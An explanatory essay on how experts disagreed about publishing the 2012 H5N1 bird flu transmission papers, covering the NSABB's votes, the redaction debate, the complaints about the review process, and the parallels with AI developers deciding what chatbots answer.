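# Resolving expert disagreement about what counts as hazardous information

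## What is hazardous information, and who decides?

Hazardous information is true information whose spread could help someone cause serious harm. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a standard example. Governments, scientific journals and, more recently, companies that build AI models have to judge which texts are hazardous, and they rely on experts to do it. The experts often disagree. In March 2012 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on biological research open to misuse, met to consider a revised manuscript on bird flu. Its 18 voting members read the same text, heard the same presentations and discussed the findings with the author. Twelve favoured communicating the data, methods and conclusions, subject to some scientific clarifications, and six opposed it. Both positions appear in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations*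 (2012).

### Information hazards and dual-use research

The broadest term in the field is *information hazard*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, though that can also do damage. Bostrom set out to catalogue the ways knowledge can hurt people and left open how those harms compare with the benefits of the same knowledge, so calling a text an information hazard is not by itself a sufficient reason to withhold it.

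Biologists mostly use a narrower vocabulary that dates from the early 2000s. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (Resnik, 2024) traces it to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, and to a series of journal papers whose results a terrorist might have used. Congress asked the National Research Council, an advisory body of scientists, to study the problem. The Council recommended a permanent source of advice for researchers, editors and officials, and the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in response.

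The same Council report, from 2004, also changed the meaning of "dual use". *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018) explains that the phrase had meant civilian and military use in physics, but came to mean beneficial and harmful use in biology. Both authors are microbiologists who sat on the NSABB for its first nine years. In 2007, the board described dual-use research as research with "the potential for both benevolent and malevolent applications".

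Dual-use research covers an enormous amount of science. Imperiale and Casadevall remark that all technologies are potentially dual use. So the NSABB marked off a much smaller class, *dual-use research of concern* (DURC), which it defined as research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could "directly" misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. The word "directly" narrows the class most, because it excludes discoveries that might help an attacker only after several further discoveries. Imperiale and Casadevall credit the definition with excluding whole fields, such as cancer research. But in borderline cases, they find "reasonably anticipated" so subjective that most scientists, reviewers and editors lack the means to apply it.

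### Dangerous subjects and enabling information

A text can discuss a dangerous subject without helping anyone cause harm. A history of smallpox, for example, need not give readers the means to spread the disease. *Enabling information* is information that would itself let a reader carry out a harmful act, and the 2012 split was over whether the manuscript contained any. The majority of the NSABB found the data "not immediately enabling", while the minority found them "immediately and directly enabling". Both sides agreed that the subject was sensitive, since the board as a whole concluded that the work still raised dual-use concerns. The board's stated presumption was that scientists should communicate their results without restriction unless a reader could directly misuse them to create a significant, near-term risk, or unless the danger is so great that no benefit could justify it.

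It is often hard to separate a subject from enabling detail. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of information hazard. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as a pathogen's sequence or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, and is close to what most people mean by enabling information. An idea hazard needs no specifics. The bare idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance that "a suitably prepared developer" requires, because such a developer can work out the rest. The same sentence can therefore enable one reader and be useless to nearly everyone else, so two experts who both understand a text correctly can still disagree about whether it is hazardous if they have different readers in mind.

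Information that has already been published can still be hazardous. An adversary has to search through countless possible ways of doing harm, so anyone who points out the most potent ones shortens the search, even if every fact was already in a library. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. It weakens the defence that the information is "already on the internet", but the defence still has some force, since a reader who could have found the material in minutes gains little from being pointed to it. Trying to conceal an idea can also draw attention to it, because someone who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after the Thatcher government tried to ban it.

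### Two errors and who pays for them

Anyone who decides whether to release a potentially hazardous text can err by releasing something harmful or by withholding something harmless. The public suffers the harm from a mistaken release, and no one can take the information back. If the information concerns a contagious disease, the victims may live in countries that had no part in the decision.

Wrongly withholding a result first harms other scientists, who cannot check it or build on it, and then the people their work would have protected. In the bird flu case, the majority of the NSABB thought the findings could improve the monitoring of viruses in birds and mammals and help officials choose strains for vaccines. They also feared that other countries would see the United States as keeping useful health information to itself, and would cooperate less in return.

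A case from 2013 shows how withholding information can go wrong. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* received a paper reporting that the available antisera could not neutralise a new botulinum toxin. The editors published it without the toxin's sequence, which they committed to keeping confidential until an antidote was available. According to Imperiale and Casadevall, other investigators could then neither verify the finding nor start on countermeasures, and later work showed that existing antisera did neutralise the toxin. Both still consider the decision responsible, given what the editors knew. But secrecy would have done more harm if the fear had been correct, because the people developing an antidote would have needed the withheld sequence.

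An editor can publish next year what they withhold today but cannot take back what they have published, which is a good argument for a short delay. It is a weaker argument for a general policy of caution, because the losses from withholding accumulate and few people see them. An attack that drew on a published paper would make headlines, but a vaccine that arrived two years late because a laboratory lacked data probably would not. Imperiale and Casadevall also point out that nobody can measure the value of research at the time of the decision. AI developers face the same imbalance. They use the term *over-refusal* for a model's refusal of a request it should have answered, and the harm falls on the student, nurse or vaccine researcher who asked.

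### Who can only advise, and who can decide

The NSABB's charter, on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, limits it to giving federal departments technical advice, guidance and recommendations. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) states that the board therefore had no legal authority in 2012 to control publication of the bird flu papers or demand changes in them. Its recommendation went to the Secretary of Health and Human Services and to Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, which had funded the work. *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) reported that they agreed with the recommendation and told the journals so. The board also depends on the government to convene it. Its charter provides for up to 25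 voting members, but the NIH roster has five, and the most recent meeting the NIH lists was in November 2024.

Funders decide whether a project gets money. Current US practice is moving to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which concerns gain-of-function research, meaning research that gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. Under this policy, an independent body reviews borderline proposals and makes a recommendation, and the funding agency makes the decision. An agency can also attach conditions to a grant, including conditions on how the researchers handle sensitive information. Funders have no such power over research they don't fund. Epstein notes that the US policies up to 2024 covered only government-funded research, and that extending them to private work would take new regulations or a new law.

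Research institutions are involved earlier in the process and see more. The 2026 policy requires a university proposing this kind of work to set up a review committee of at least five members with life sciences expertise, who analyse the risks and benefits with the researcher. A designated official must then certify the application under penalty of law. The university can stop its own staff from going ahead, but it cannot award the grant and has no say in what a journal prints.

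Journal editors decide what their own journals publish. The U.S. Government only suggests that they "could consider" stricter review for manuscripts of this kind. Imperiale and Casadevall observe that journals often have to make these decisions alone and are poorly equipped to do so. They argued for a national board to help editors, which did not exist in 2018. If an editor rejects a manuscript, the author can still post it on a preprint server, which carries papers before peer review, or pay a predatory journal to publish it.

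### Open or classified

A Cold War policy has left American officials little room for a middle course between publication and secrecy. The White House issued the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as NSDD-189, out of concern that Soviet-bloc countries were acquiring American technology for military use. A National Academy of Sciences study had already found that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the leak, so the Reagan administration declared that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". It defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development.

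When national security requires control over federally funded research of this sort, the mechanism is classification, the government's formal system of secrecy. Before awarding a grant, each agency is supposed to decide whether to classify the research. If it does not classify the research, it may not restrict how scientists conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

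Imperiale and Casadevall summarise the result as a choice between open publication and classification, with nothing in between. This caused difficulty with the bird flu papers. The board first recommended publishing them with certain details removed, but under the directive officials could impose such a cut only by invoking export control law. Classification was impractical because the researchers had done the work in an unclassified setting. The exception for statutes makes the choice slightly less stark than the summary suggests, and a commentary from the period, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, argued that a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum could let the administration reassert control. The directive also constrains federal agencies, not editors, who can still agree with an author to leave something out, as happened in the botulinum case. In 2012 the majority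 and the minority of the NSABB agreed on the need for something NSDD-189 does not provide, a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who have a legitimate reason to see them.

### From papers to model outputs

AI developers are the newest decision-makers, and they have more freedom than any of the others. The choice between open and classified applies to federally funded fundamental research, so it does not bind a company that runs a commercial chatbot. Within the law, the company can have its model answer in full, answer in part, refuse, or answer only users whose identity it has checked. The company also writes the rules, applies them and hears any complaints, roles that are split among several bodies in biology.

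Government involvement on this side has so far been mostly monitoring. The U.S. Government exempted purely computational research from its 2026 prohibitions, except where foreign entities of concern take part, and assigned an interagency group to monitor the overlap of biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes a warning that AI may erode "the knowledge barriers which have historically prevented bad actors from obtaining biological weapons". The NSABB, which only issues advice, has a working group instructed to study how to test AI models for dual-use biology skills and how to reduce misuse without hindering legitimate users.

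Procedures designed for papers are hard to apply to model outputs. Reviewers can all read the same finished manuscript before ruling on it. A model answers individual users on request, within seconds, and a small change in the question can change the answer. The developer therefore has to settle most cases in advance, by drawing up categories and training the model or a filter to recognise them. Experts can help write the categories and check samples afterwards, but they cannot read everything. The NSABB spent two days on two manuscripts. At that pace, the same 18 people could review at most 365 texts a year, and a popular chatbot writes that many in moments.

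Readers of a paper have to fill its gaps from their own training, and some can't. Someone using a chatbot can ask about whatever they did not understand, so a series of answers may enable them to cause harm when no single answer would have. The potential benefit is also smaller, because a chatbot's answer goes to one person, whereas a published finding can inform public health laboratories worldwide. No outside scientist gets the chance to notice that the chatbot's answer is dangerous or wrong. Models do make mistakes, and false information is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, so an expert who rates a model's output has to judge whether it is correct as well as whether it would help an attacker, usually without the data and methods that a manuscript would supply.

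## How was the 2012 dispute over the bird flu papers settled?

In November 2011 the NSABB unanimously opposed publishing the bird flu research in full. It considered the research again in March 2012 and voted 12 to 6 for publication. The US government accepted the board's advice both times, and its second acceptance cleared the way for the papers to appear. That ended the dispute over the papers, but the experts went on disagreeing. Several dissenters criticised how the board had reached its decision, and the acting chair said that even the members who had voted for publication were uneasy.

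### The first review

H5N1 bird flu had infected about 600 people by early 2012 and killed nearly 60% of the confirmed cases. It rarely spread from person to person, and health officials wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. In 2006 an expert panel convened by the NIH made this a research priority, and the NIH then funded two teams to work on it. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo. Both produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

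Nobody had flagged the projects as open to misuse when the NIH funded them. A member of the 2006 panel recalled close attention to laboratory safety but said that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, which *Nature* first published in May 2012. Those concerns arose in September 2011, when Fouchier described his results in ominous terms at a conference in Malta. The White House's national security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services, which asked the NSABB for advice, as the retired judge and NSABB member Susan Ehrlich explained in *H5N1* (2014).

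On 12 October 2011 eight members of the board began to receive the two manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they recommended redacting the papers, so that the journals would publish the conclusions and only approved scientists and health officials would see the methods and data.

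The board had never recommended a restriction before. In 2005 it had reviewed papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus and backed full publication, a decision that Paul Keim, the microbiologist who was acting chair in 2012, later partly regretted. This time the ease of repeating the work worried members most. Arturo Casadevall was at first "very uncomfortable" with redaction, which he saw as a slippery slope, but changed his mind after reading the data and the expert analysis. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher, stressed that no one could take the information back after publication. In a joint statement of January 2012, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the members called the potential for public harm "of unusually high magnitude". They argued that publishing the result without the methods would be enough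 to alert the world to the danger, and so would give society most of the benefit.

The board was unanimous on only part of this first decision, though accounts tend to call the whole decision unanimous. Holtcamp (2012), for example, reported in *One Study, Two Paths* that the whole board voted for redaction. But in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012), the acting chair said that the board unanimously opposed full publication and then recommended redaction instead "by a split vote", for which he gave no count. The members agreed that the papers were hazardous but disagreed about what to do with them, and the January statement mentioned only the agreement.

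On 20 December the department announced that it had accepted the advice and passed it to the authors and editors as "non-binding recommendations". They agreed to comply, but Holtcamp notes that *Science* did so on the condition that the government provide a written, transparent plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them. Officials said they were working on one. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in the most contentious experiments to allow time for discussion.

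Redaction therefore depended on a distribution system that did not exist. Keim said later that the researchers and the people who would not get the data all hated the idea, and that the government "couldn't figure out how to do it". The late start made all of this harder. The NSABB had urged institutions in 2007 to identify such risks at the earliest stage of a project, but the government did not adopt a policy to that effect until March 2012. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist on the board, complained that members were having the discussion "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute".

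### A second panel in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) gathered 22 participants in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security and heard short presentations from the researchers. According to their report, they preferred full disclosure "from a public health perspective" and reached a consensus that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. This was because the methods were not new, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what had been removed, and because no mechanism existed for sending the details to laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential. Before publication, the participants wanted a plan for explaining the studies to the public and a review of the safety and security questions that the studies raised.

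Two groups of experts had read the papers and given opposite advice. The NSABB included lawyers, security specialists and public health experts as well as microbiologists, whereas Scientific American describes the Geneva participants as mostly academic flu researchers. Some of them had been directly involved in the work, and others came from countries where the virus was circulating. The WHO also gave the Geneva group a narrower task, asking it to find practical answers on access to the findings and leave the broader debate for another meeting.

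The WHO had its own reason to worry about secrecy. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, its member states had adopted a framework under which countries share flu viruses and receive a share of the resulting benefits. If the United States withheld findings from the countries where H5N1 was killing people, those countries might stop sending samples. This was a legitimate public health concern and does not make the Geneva advice wrong, but the meeting was not an independent check on the first review. Anthony Fauci took part in it, and he was both a non-voting member of the NSABB and the head of the NIH institute that had funded both teams.

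### What changed before the second vote

The NIH asked the board to meet again on 29 and 30 March in Bethesda, Maryland. Members spent two hours reading the revised manuscripts in silence while about 60 officials, administrators and non-voting members watched. The authors then gave presentations, and the board questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. The board voted after further briefings and deliberation.

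The revised manuscripts were the official reason for the meeting. A month earlier, at a public event in Washington, Fouchier had said that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air and that it spread less readily than seasonal flu. He had previously called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*, Cohen (2012) asked Fauci how much of this was new. Fauci replied that it was "overwhelmingly less about new data" than about a clear understanding of the old data. All seven board members whom *Science* contacted said that, on first impression, the clarifications had not changed their views. After the March meeting, Relman had still seen nothing that weakened the evidence of spread between mammals or convinced him that the virus was milder than its natural parent.

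The board heard new, unpublished field data on how the virus was evolving in nature. The majority cited these data to support its view that the papers' findings could help with monitoring. Relman said he did not have enough time to assess some of the new data presented at the meeting, which had not yet been peer-reviewed.

The members also received a classified briefing from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center. Its details are secret, but Keim testified that it left many members with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers was very likely to have undesirable political consequences. He was franker under questioning at a hearing on 26 April, transcribed in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012). He said that most members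 were academic scientists who "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". The briefers spoke at the "secret" level and told the board that the supporting information had a higher classification, so members could not examine the data or the assumptions. Keim thought the briefing had "a great effect" on the outcome. It may have mattered as much as the evidence from a virologist whom the board could question for two hours about his ferret experiments.

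Finally, redaction was no longer an option. Francis Collins, the NIH director, told the board that export-control rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to quickly set up a system for selective release. Members also heard that such a system could endanger the WHO's virus-sharing framework. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, told Holtcamp that no good international mechanism existed for getting the details to those who needed them and that "no agency was willing to take it on". Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that members had to choose between full publication and no publication.

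This makes the March vote hard to interpret. A member who believed in November that the methods were dangerous and the conclusions valuable had good reason to choose redaction. Once redaction was no longer an option, that member could have voted either way in March without changing their mind about the hazard. Keim and several others said they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to certain data. Keim also told the Senate that the split was "highly significant" and that the board still saw great potential for misuse in experiments of this type. The majority did state in writing that the data were not immediately enabling, so the loss of the redaction option does not fully explain the change. But the board published vote counts only for its recommendations, so no one outside can tell how many of the twelve thought the paper was safe and how many thought publishing it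 was the less bad option.

### What the majority and the minority wrote

The board voted on each paper separately, which was one of the better features of the procedure. All 18 members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. Keim told the senators that Kawaoka's team had worked with a less dangerous virus, a built-in safeguard that Fouchier's experiment lacked. If the board had treated the two papers as a pair, as the Geneva panel had, the six dissenters would have had to oppose a paper they considered acceptable or approve one they considered dangerous.

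Besides the scientific clarifications, the majority set the condition that Fouchier's paper not include additional information that would enable someone to make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. The NSABB published the two sides' reasons, which compare as follows.

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Would the Fouchier manuscript enable misuse in the near term? | No, the data are "not immediately enabling" | Yes, they are "immediately and directly enabling" |
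| Was the modified virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets? | It did not appear to be | It spread, and it appeared to be as lethal as the natural strain |
| Would the data help to monitor the virus in nature? | They may improve monitoring and the assessment of circulating strains | They may help, but natural strains may evolve differently, and attention to the laboratory results could distract from more important changes |
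| How soon would the benefits come? | The data are directly applicable to current and future monitoring | The benefits are unlikely to be fully realised in the near term, partly because monitoring systems are poorly equipped |
| Does pandemic preparedness depend on international cooperation? | Yes, and withholding the data could damage it | Yes, in general |
| Is there a need for a secure way to share sensitive findings? | Yes, urgently | Yes, urgently |

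Both groups applied the same test, whether someone could directly misuse the information in the near term. They gave different answers mainly because they disagreed about the facts, including how dangerous the virus was. Keim told the senators that the experiments had used a relatively small number of ferrets, which made the data "less than definitive in some cases". Fouchier and Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and opposed publication, disagreed about which result of the same research was the better guide to a human outbreak. Fouchier emphasised the animals that had caught the virus through the air and survived. Inglesby emphasised that the virus killed ferrets that received it directly, as the natural strain does, and said he had seen no public evidence that it would be milder in people.

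The other disputed fact was how soon anyone could use the findings. Inglesby, who was not on the board, gave the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs a fuller version of the minority's case. He said that monitoring programmes collected little genetic data on bird flu and analysed very little of it in real time. Even if they detected a worrying change in a flock, the response would still be to cull the birds. Fauci answered that the NIH would support very little research if it looked only at short-term benefits, because knowledge accumulates in small steps. That is a good defence of doing the research, but it does less to justify immediate publication, because a benefit that is years away loses little from a delay. But a delay is only useful if someone uses it to build a safer way of sharing the findings, and the board had just heard that nobody could do that quickly.

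Readers can follow the argument in this detail because the board published the minority's reasons alongside the majority's. The dissenters shared the majority's general aims, including better oversight of such research, though an official who saw only the 12 to 6 vote might have guessed that they cared less about open science. The two sides differed on how lethal one virus was and how ready monitoring systems were, and further work could clarify both.

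The government did not have to answer the dissent, and it did not do so publicly. When Collins announced in April that he and the Health Secretary accepted the advice, he reported the 12-to-6 count but gave only the majority's reasons. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after a separate review under Dutch export-control law.

### Osterholm's charges and the NIH's reply

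Osterholm, who directed the Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy at the University of Minnesota, had voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's. On 12 April he sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, with copies to his fellow board members. The letter leaked to the press within a day. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) sets out his charges, and its *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) gives Patterson's reply of 25 April. Osterholm's centre publishes CIDRAP News, but both articles report the letters in detail, and he declined to add anything to either.

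His main charge was that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He said he was not suggesting a sinister motive, but he thought they had wanted a way out of a difficult situation more than a careful analysis of risks and benefits. Patterson replied in a letter, quoted in 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012), that there was "no 'right answer' towards which we sought to steer the committee". She added that the NIH had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March, eight days before the meeting, and could find no comments from him.

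Osterholm also objected that the experts who spoke had an interest in the result. The board needed to know whether people without great expertise or resources could repeat the experiments, and the experts who addressed that question did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka. Patterson answered that the board's members were themselves experts, chosen for their ability to give impartial advice, and that they had discussed at length whether the manuscripts were enabling. This does not fully answer the objection, because impartial members can still be poorly informed if everyone who briefs them is on the same side.

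The two letters contradict each other on one point. Osterholm wrote that he had tried to have a group of senior flu experts invited, but Patterson wrote that the NIH had received no suggestions from him, and Fauci told the Senate the same. Osterholm also complained that the board had heard from nobody involved in frontline monitoring of H5N1, although much of the case for publication rested on the data's value for monitoring. Patterson pointed to two witnesses, an official from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO's assistant director-general for health security. Both were relevant, but Osterholm had asked for people working on the front line.

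He was harshest about the security briefing, which he called one of the most incomplete and "useless" he had ever heard. Among other gaps, it had not covered the risk that irresponsible researchers would repeat the work without proper precautions. Patterson could not discuss the contents, but she said that the briefers represented several agencies and had answered questions thoughtfully, and that many members had told her the session was "thorough and helpful". Both accounts could be accurate, since a briefing can be clear and useful to its audience and still omit an important risk.

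In his last complaint, Osterholm wrote that the board had "just kicked the can down the road" by dealing with two manuscripts and leaving the policy question open. Fouchier had disclosed a further, unpublished result at the meeting, and Osterholm expected it to raise the same problems when it reached a journal. Patterson thought he was confusing a specific task with a larger issue that needed international discussion. She was right about what the government had asked the board to do. But Keim quoted a similar remark from a board member in his testimony, and agreed that cases like this would arise again.

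Keim's account of the agenda is especially useful because he chaired the board and was defending its work. Asked about the letter, he said of the alleged bias in the witness list, "I think that is true." The main speakers were the two investigators, who wanted their papers published, and a third researcher who collaborated with both teams. Keim did not think this had distorted the result, because scientists examine the work of interested colleagues all the time and the members had asked very tough questions. His defence is persuasive for the evidence the board heard, but less so for evidence that nobody presented, such as a sceptical assessment of what monitoring programmes could do with the data. Keim's account supports Osterholm's claim that the speakers were one-sided, but it does not establish that officials arranged this to change the vote.

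The board also had only about six hours for fact-finding in the reassessment, according to Keim, who said it had never planned a debate between opposing witnesses. He considered even the first review, which had lasted more than five weeks, too short for the amount of science involved. Relman felt that the reassessment was unbalanced and said that people should ask questions about its "manner and process."

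### Ehrlich's proposal for an independent commission

The NIH had funded the research and also managed and supported the board judging whether it should be published. Many of the board's members held NIH grants. *Nature* asked Michael Imperiale whether members might have feared the consequences of voting against publication. He answered, "I'd be lying if I didn't say that that thought crossed my mind." He added that he had followed his conscience in favouring publication of both papers. Fauci called the idea that his institute would take revenge on members "preposterous".

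The NIH influenced the review, although no one has produced evidence that a member voted out of fear for a grant. Its staff drew up the agenda, and Collins, its director, told the members that the option they had chosen in November was unworkable. He may well have been right, since the Geneva panel had reached the same conclusion about redaction, but he led the agency that had paid for the research and would have had to defend the restriction.

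Ehrlich, one of the six dissenters, concluded that the NSABB had not proved "an exemplary model". In her 2014 article, she proposed replacing it with a presidential commission that had its own staff and budget and was separate from any department. It could convene itself, set its own agenda and call experts from outside government, and its members would have access to security information. Agencies could nominate some members, but the membership would also reflect other interests, including the public's. Representatives of interested agencies could attend without a vote, and an agency that had funded the research under review could take only a limited part in the discussion. The commission would also advise universities and journal editors who asked for help.

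Most of these provisions respond to a specific complaint about March 2012. A commission that set its own agenda could not blame the NIH for the list of speakers, and one with access to the underlying intelligence would not have to trust a summary of it. The problems caused by secrecy would be harder to fix. Ehrlich wrote that the confidentiality of the review had led to leaks, misunderstandings and reporting errors, which damaged the board's credibility while its members, bound by confidentiality, could not correct them. One such error was a television report that Fouchier's virus had killed all 40 of the animals exposed to it through the air. She acknowledged that the board had looked for a satisfactory balance between openness and security without finding one, and her plan does not provide one either.

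Ehrlich also left open how much power the commission should have. She asked whether its guidance should control an agency's funding decision, perhaps with an appeal to a Cabinet officer or the National Security Council, and how anyone would enforce it. An independent commission would also have faced the same scientific uncertainty in March 2012. It could have heard from more witnesses and taken more time, but it would have had results from the same small number of ferrets, and its members might well have disagreed about them too.

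## Why do experts disagree about the same text?

The members of the NSABB all read the same bird flu manuscripts, but much of their disagreement was about things the manuscripts didn't cover. To judge whether a text would help someone cause mass harm, an expert has to estimate who might read it, what those readers can do in a laboratory, and what they could have found elsewhere. The expert also has to guess what the world would lose if the text stayed private.

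*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, splits the risk of a biological attack into six parameters, including the number of people with the intent and resources, their chances of technical and operational success, the likelihood of an epidemic and the number of deaths. Multiplying the parameters compounds small differences between experts. If two experts understood the text in exactly the same way but differed by a factor of three on each parameter, always in the same direction, their overall risk estimates would be more than 700 times apart.

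### Hands-on skill

Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security at Cornell University, studied how experts had judged the bird flu work. She summarised her findings in *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, a 2014 Belfer Center policy brief for the journal *International Security*. She distinguishes the explicit knowledge that scientists write down in articles and textbooks from tacit knowledge. The latter is the skill they pick up by working in a laboratory, often from colleagues, and never fully write down. An expert who thinks tacit knowledge matters a great deal will find a published method less alarming, because someone who has only the paper may fail at steps that the original researchers perform by habit.

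Vogel found that the NSABB had concentrated on the written details. Its members talked to Fouchier and Kawaoka, but they did not visit the laboratories or hold in-depth interviews with the teams that had spent several years on the experiments. They therefore could not tell how much the work depended on those teams' particular skills, which Vogel considers critical to whether a terrorist group could repeat it. This is a fair criticism of the process, but visits might have shown either that the work needed rare skills or that a competent graduate student could have done it. Without knowing which was true, both the majority and the minority had to guess whether the data were enabling.

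AI models may weaken the protection that tacit knowledge provides. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, which is the kind of help a novice would otherwise need from an experienced colleague. Most participants did not expect a model to manage this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. Experts may now rate the same paper quite differently depending on whether they imagine its reader working alone or with a capable AI assistant.

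### Possible attackers

Confirmed biological attacks are so rare that experts have little evidence about who would attempt one. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, argued that anyone analysing the security risks of research must first establish how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security and how vulnerable legitimate research is to misuse. They ran a Delphi survey, which collects experts' answers over several rounds, and invited people responsible for public policy on bioweapons. Opinions differed widely, according to an Ars Technica article reposted as *Risk* (2015), under a headline saying that "no one really knows" how likely an attack is. A government would consult people like these about a dangerous manuscript, so choosing advisers with more policy experience would probably not have produced agreement.

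An average can make a group of experts look more certain than it is. Senator Richard Lugar surveyed security experts in 2005, and on average they gave a 32.6% chance of a biological attack on the United States within ten years, a figure precise enough to suggest real knowledge (Johns Hopkins APL, 2024). When the same survey asked about a nuclear attack, 62% of respondents put the chance between 10% and 50%. The top of that range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom.

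Experts can also draw opposite lessons from one event. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that the anthrax in the 2001 letters appears to have come from a US biodefence laboratory with capabilities far beyond any terrorist's. It treats this as evidence that officials exaggerate the terrorist threat. But the case also suggests that an attacker might be a trained scientist who already has the necessary hands-on skill. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who had opposed publication in 2012, made a similar point about insiders in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They noted that scientists had used pathogens from their own laboratories to cause harm before, and complained that many colleagues dismissed deliberate misuse of published methods "out of hand".

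Intelligence agencies might have helped settle who the likely readers were, but Vogel found that the analysts responsible for assessing life-science threats had no access to the bird flu manuscripts or the NSABB's deliberations. The board involved the intelligence community only after making its first recommendations. The scientists who had read the papers knew little about potential attackers. Vogel proposed a standing forum where scientists and analysts could exchange information, with a mediator to bring out the strengths and weaknesses of each position. She also wanted social scientists to take part, because they study terrorists' motives and the practical difficulty of repeating experiments.

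### New information and its benefits

The Geneva panel had thought redaction pointless partly because the methods in the bird flu papers were not new, but the papers did contain a new conclusion. Adolfo García-Sastre led the NIH award that supported both teams. Swazo (2013), in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, reports him saying that the results had ruled out a common hypothesis among flu virologists, that H5N1 might be structurally unfit to spread between mammals. This finding was valuable to science, but any would-be attacker could also learn from it that such a virus was possible, which makes it an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. Experts can therefore disagree about how much new information the papers contain, depending on whether they compare the methods with earlier literature or look at the conclusion.

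A text can also be more useful for one purpose than another. Using the ferret studies for monitoring means looking for the same genetic changes in wild viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that these changes are unreliable warning signs because their effects depend on the rest of the virus's genome. Experts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had used such signs when deciding to send teams to Cambodia, but nobody has ever identified a pandemic strain in advance, so nobody knows whether the signs improved the decision. A monitoring programme needs signs that hold for many strains, whereas an attacker needs only one virus that works, so someone can consistently doubt a paper's benefits and fear its misuse.

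Experts who agree on the benefits may still compare them with different alternatives. Lipsitch and Inglesby compared the flu experiments with what the same money could achieve in other flu research or in public health, and demanded a benefit that safer work could not provide. Imperiale and Casadevall began with the importance of the scientific question. They argued that an experiment in safe conditions can be justified if officials need to know whether a wild virus could spread between mammals, but they saw no such medical need to give HIV a new means of transmission. The comparison with other research matters most before the work begins. Once a finished manuscript reaches an editor, the money is spent, and the editor has to judge how much good publication would do compared with withholding the manuscript.

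### Two estimates from the same accident records

The best-documented disagreement among experts in this field concerns laboratory accidents. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and two other respiratory viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby then published an estimate in *mBio* of the chance that such work would accidentally start a pandemic, and Fouchier replied in January 2015. Neither calculation measures how dangerous a published paper is, but both sides showed their arithmetic, so readers can find exactly where they disagreed.

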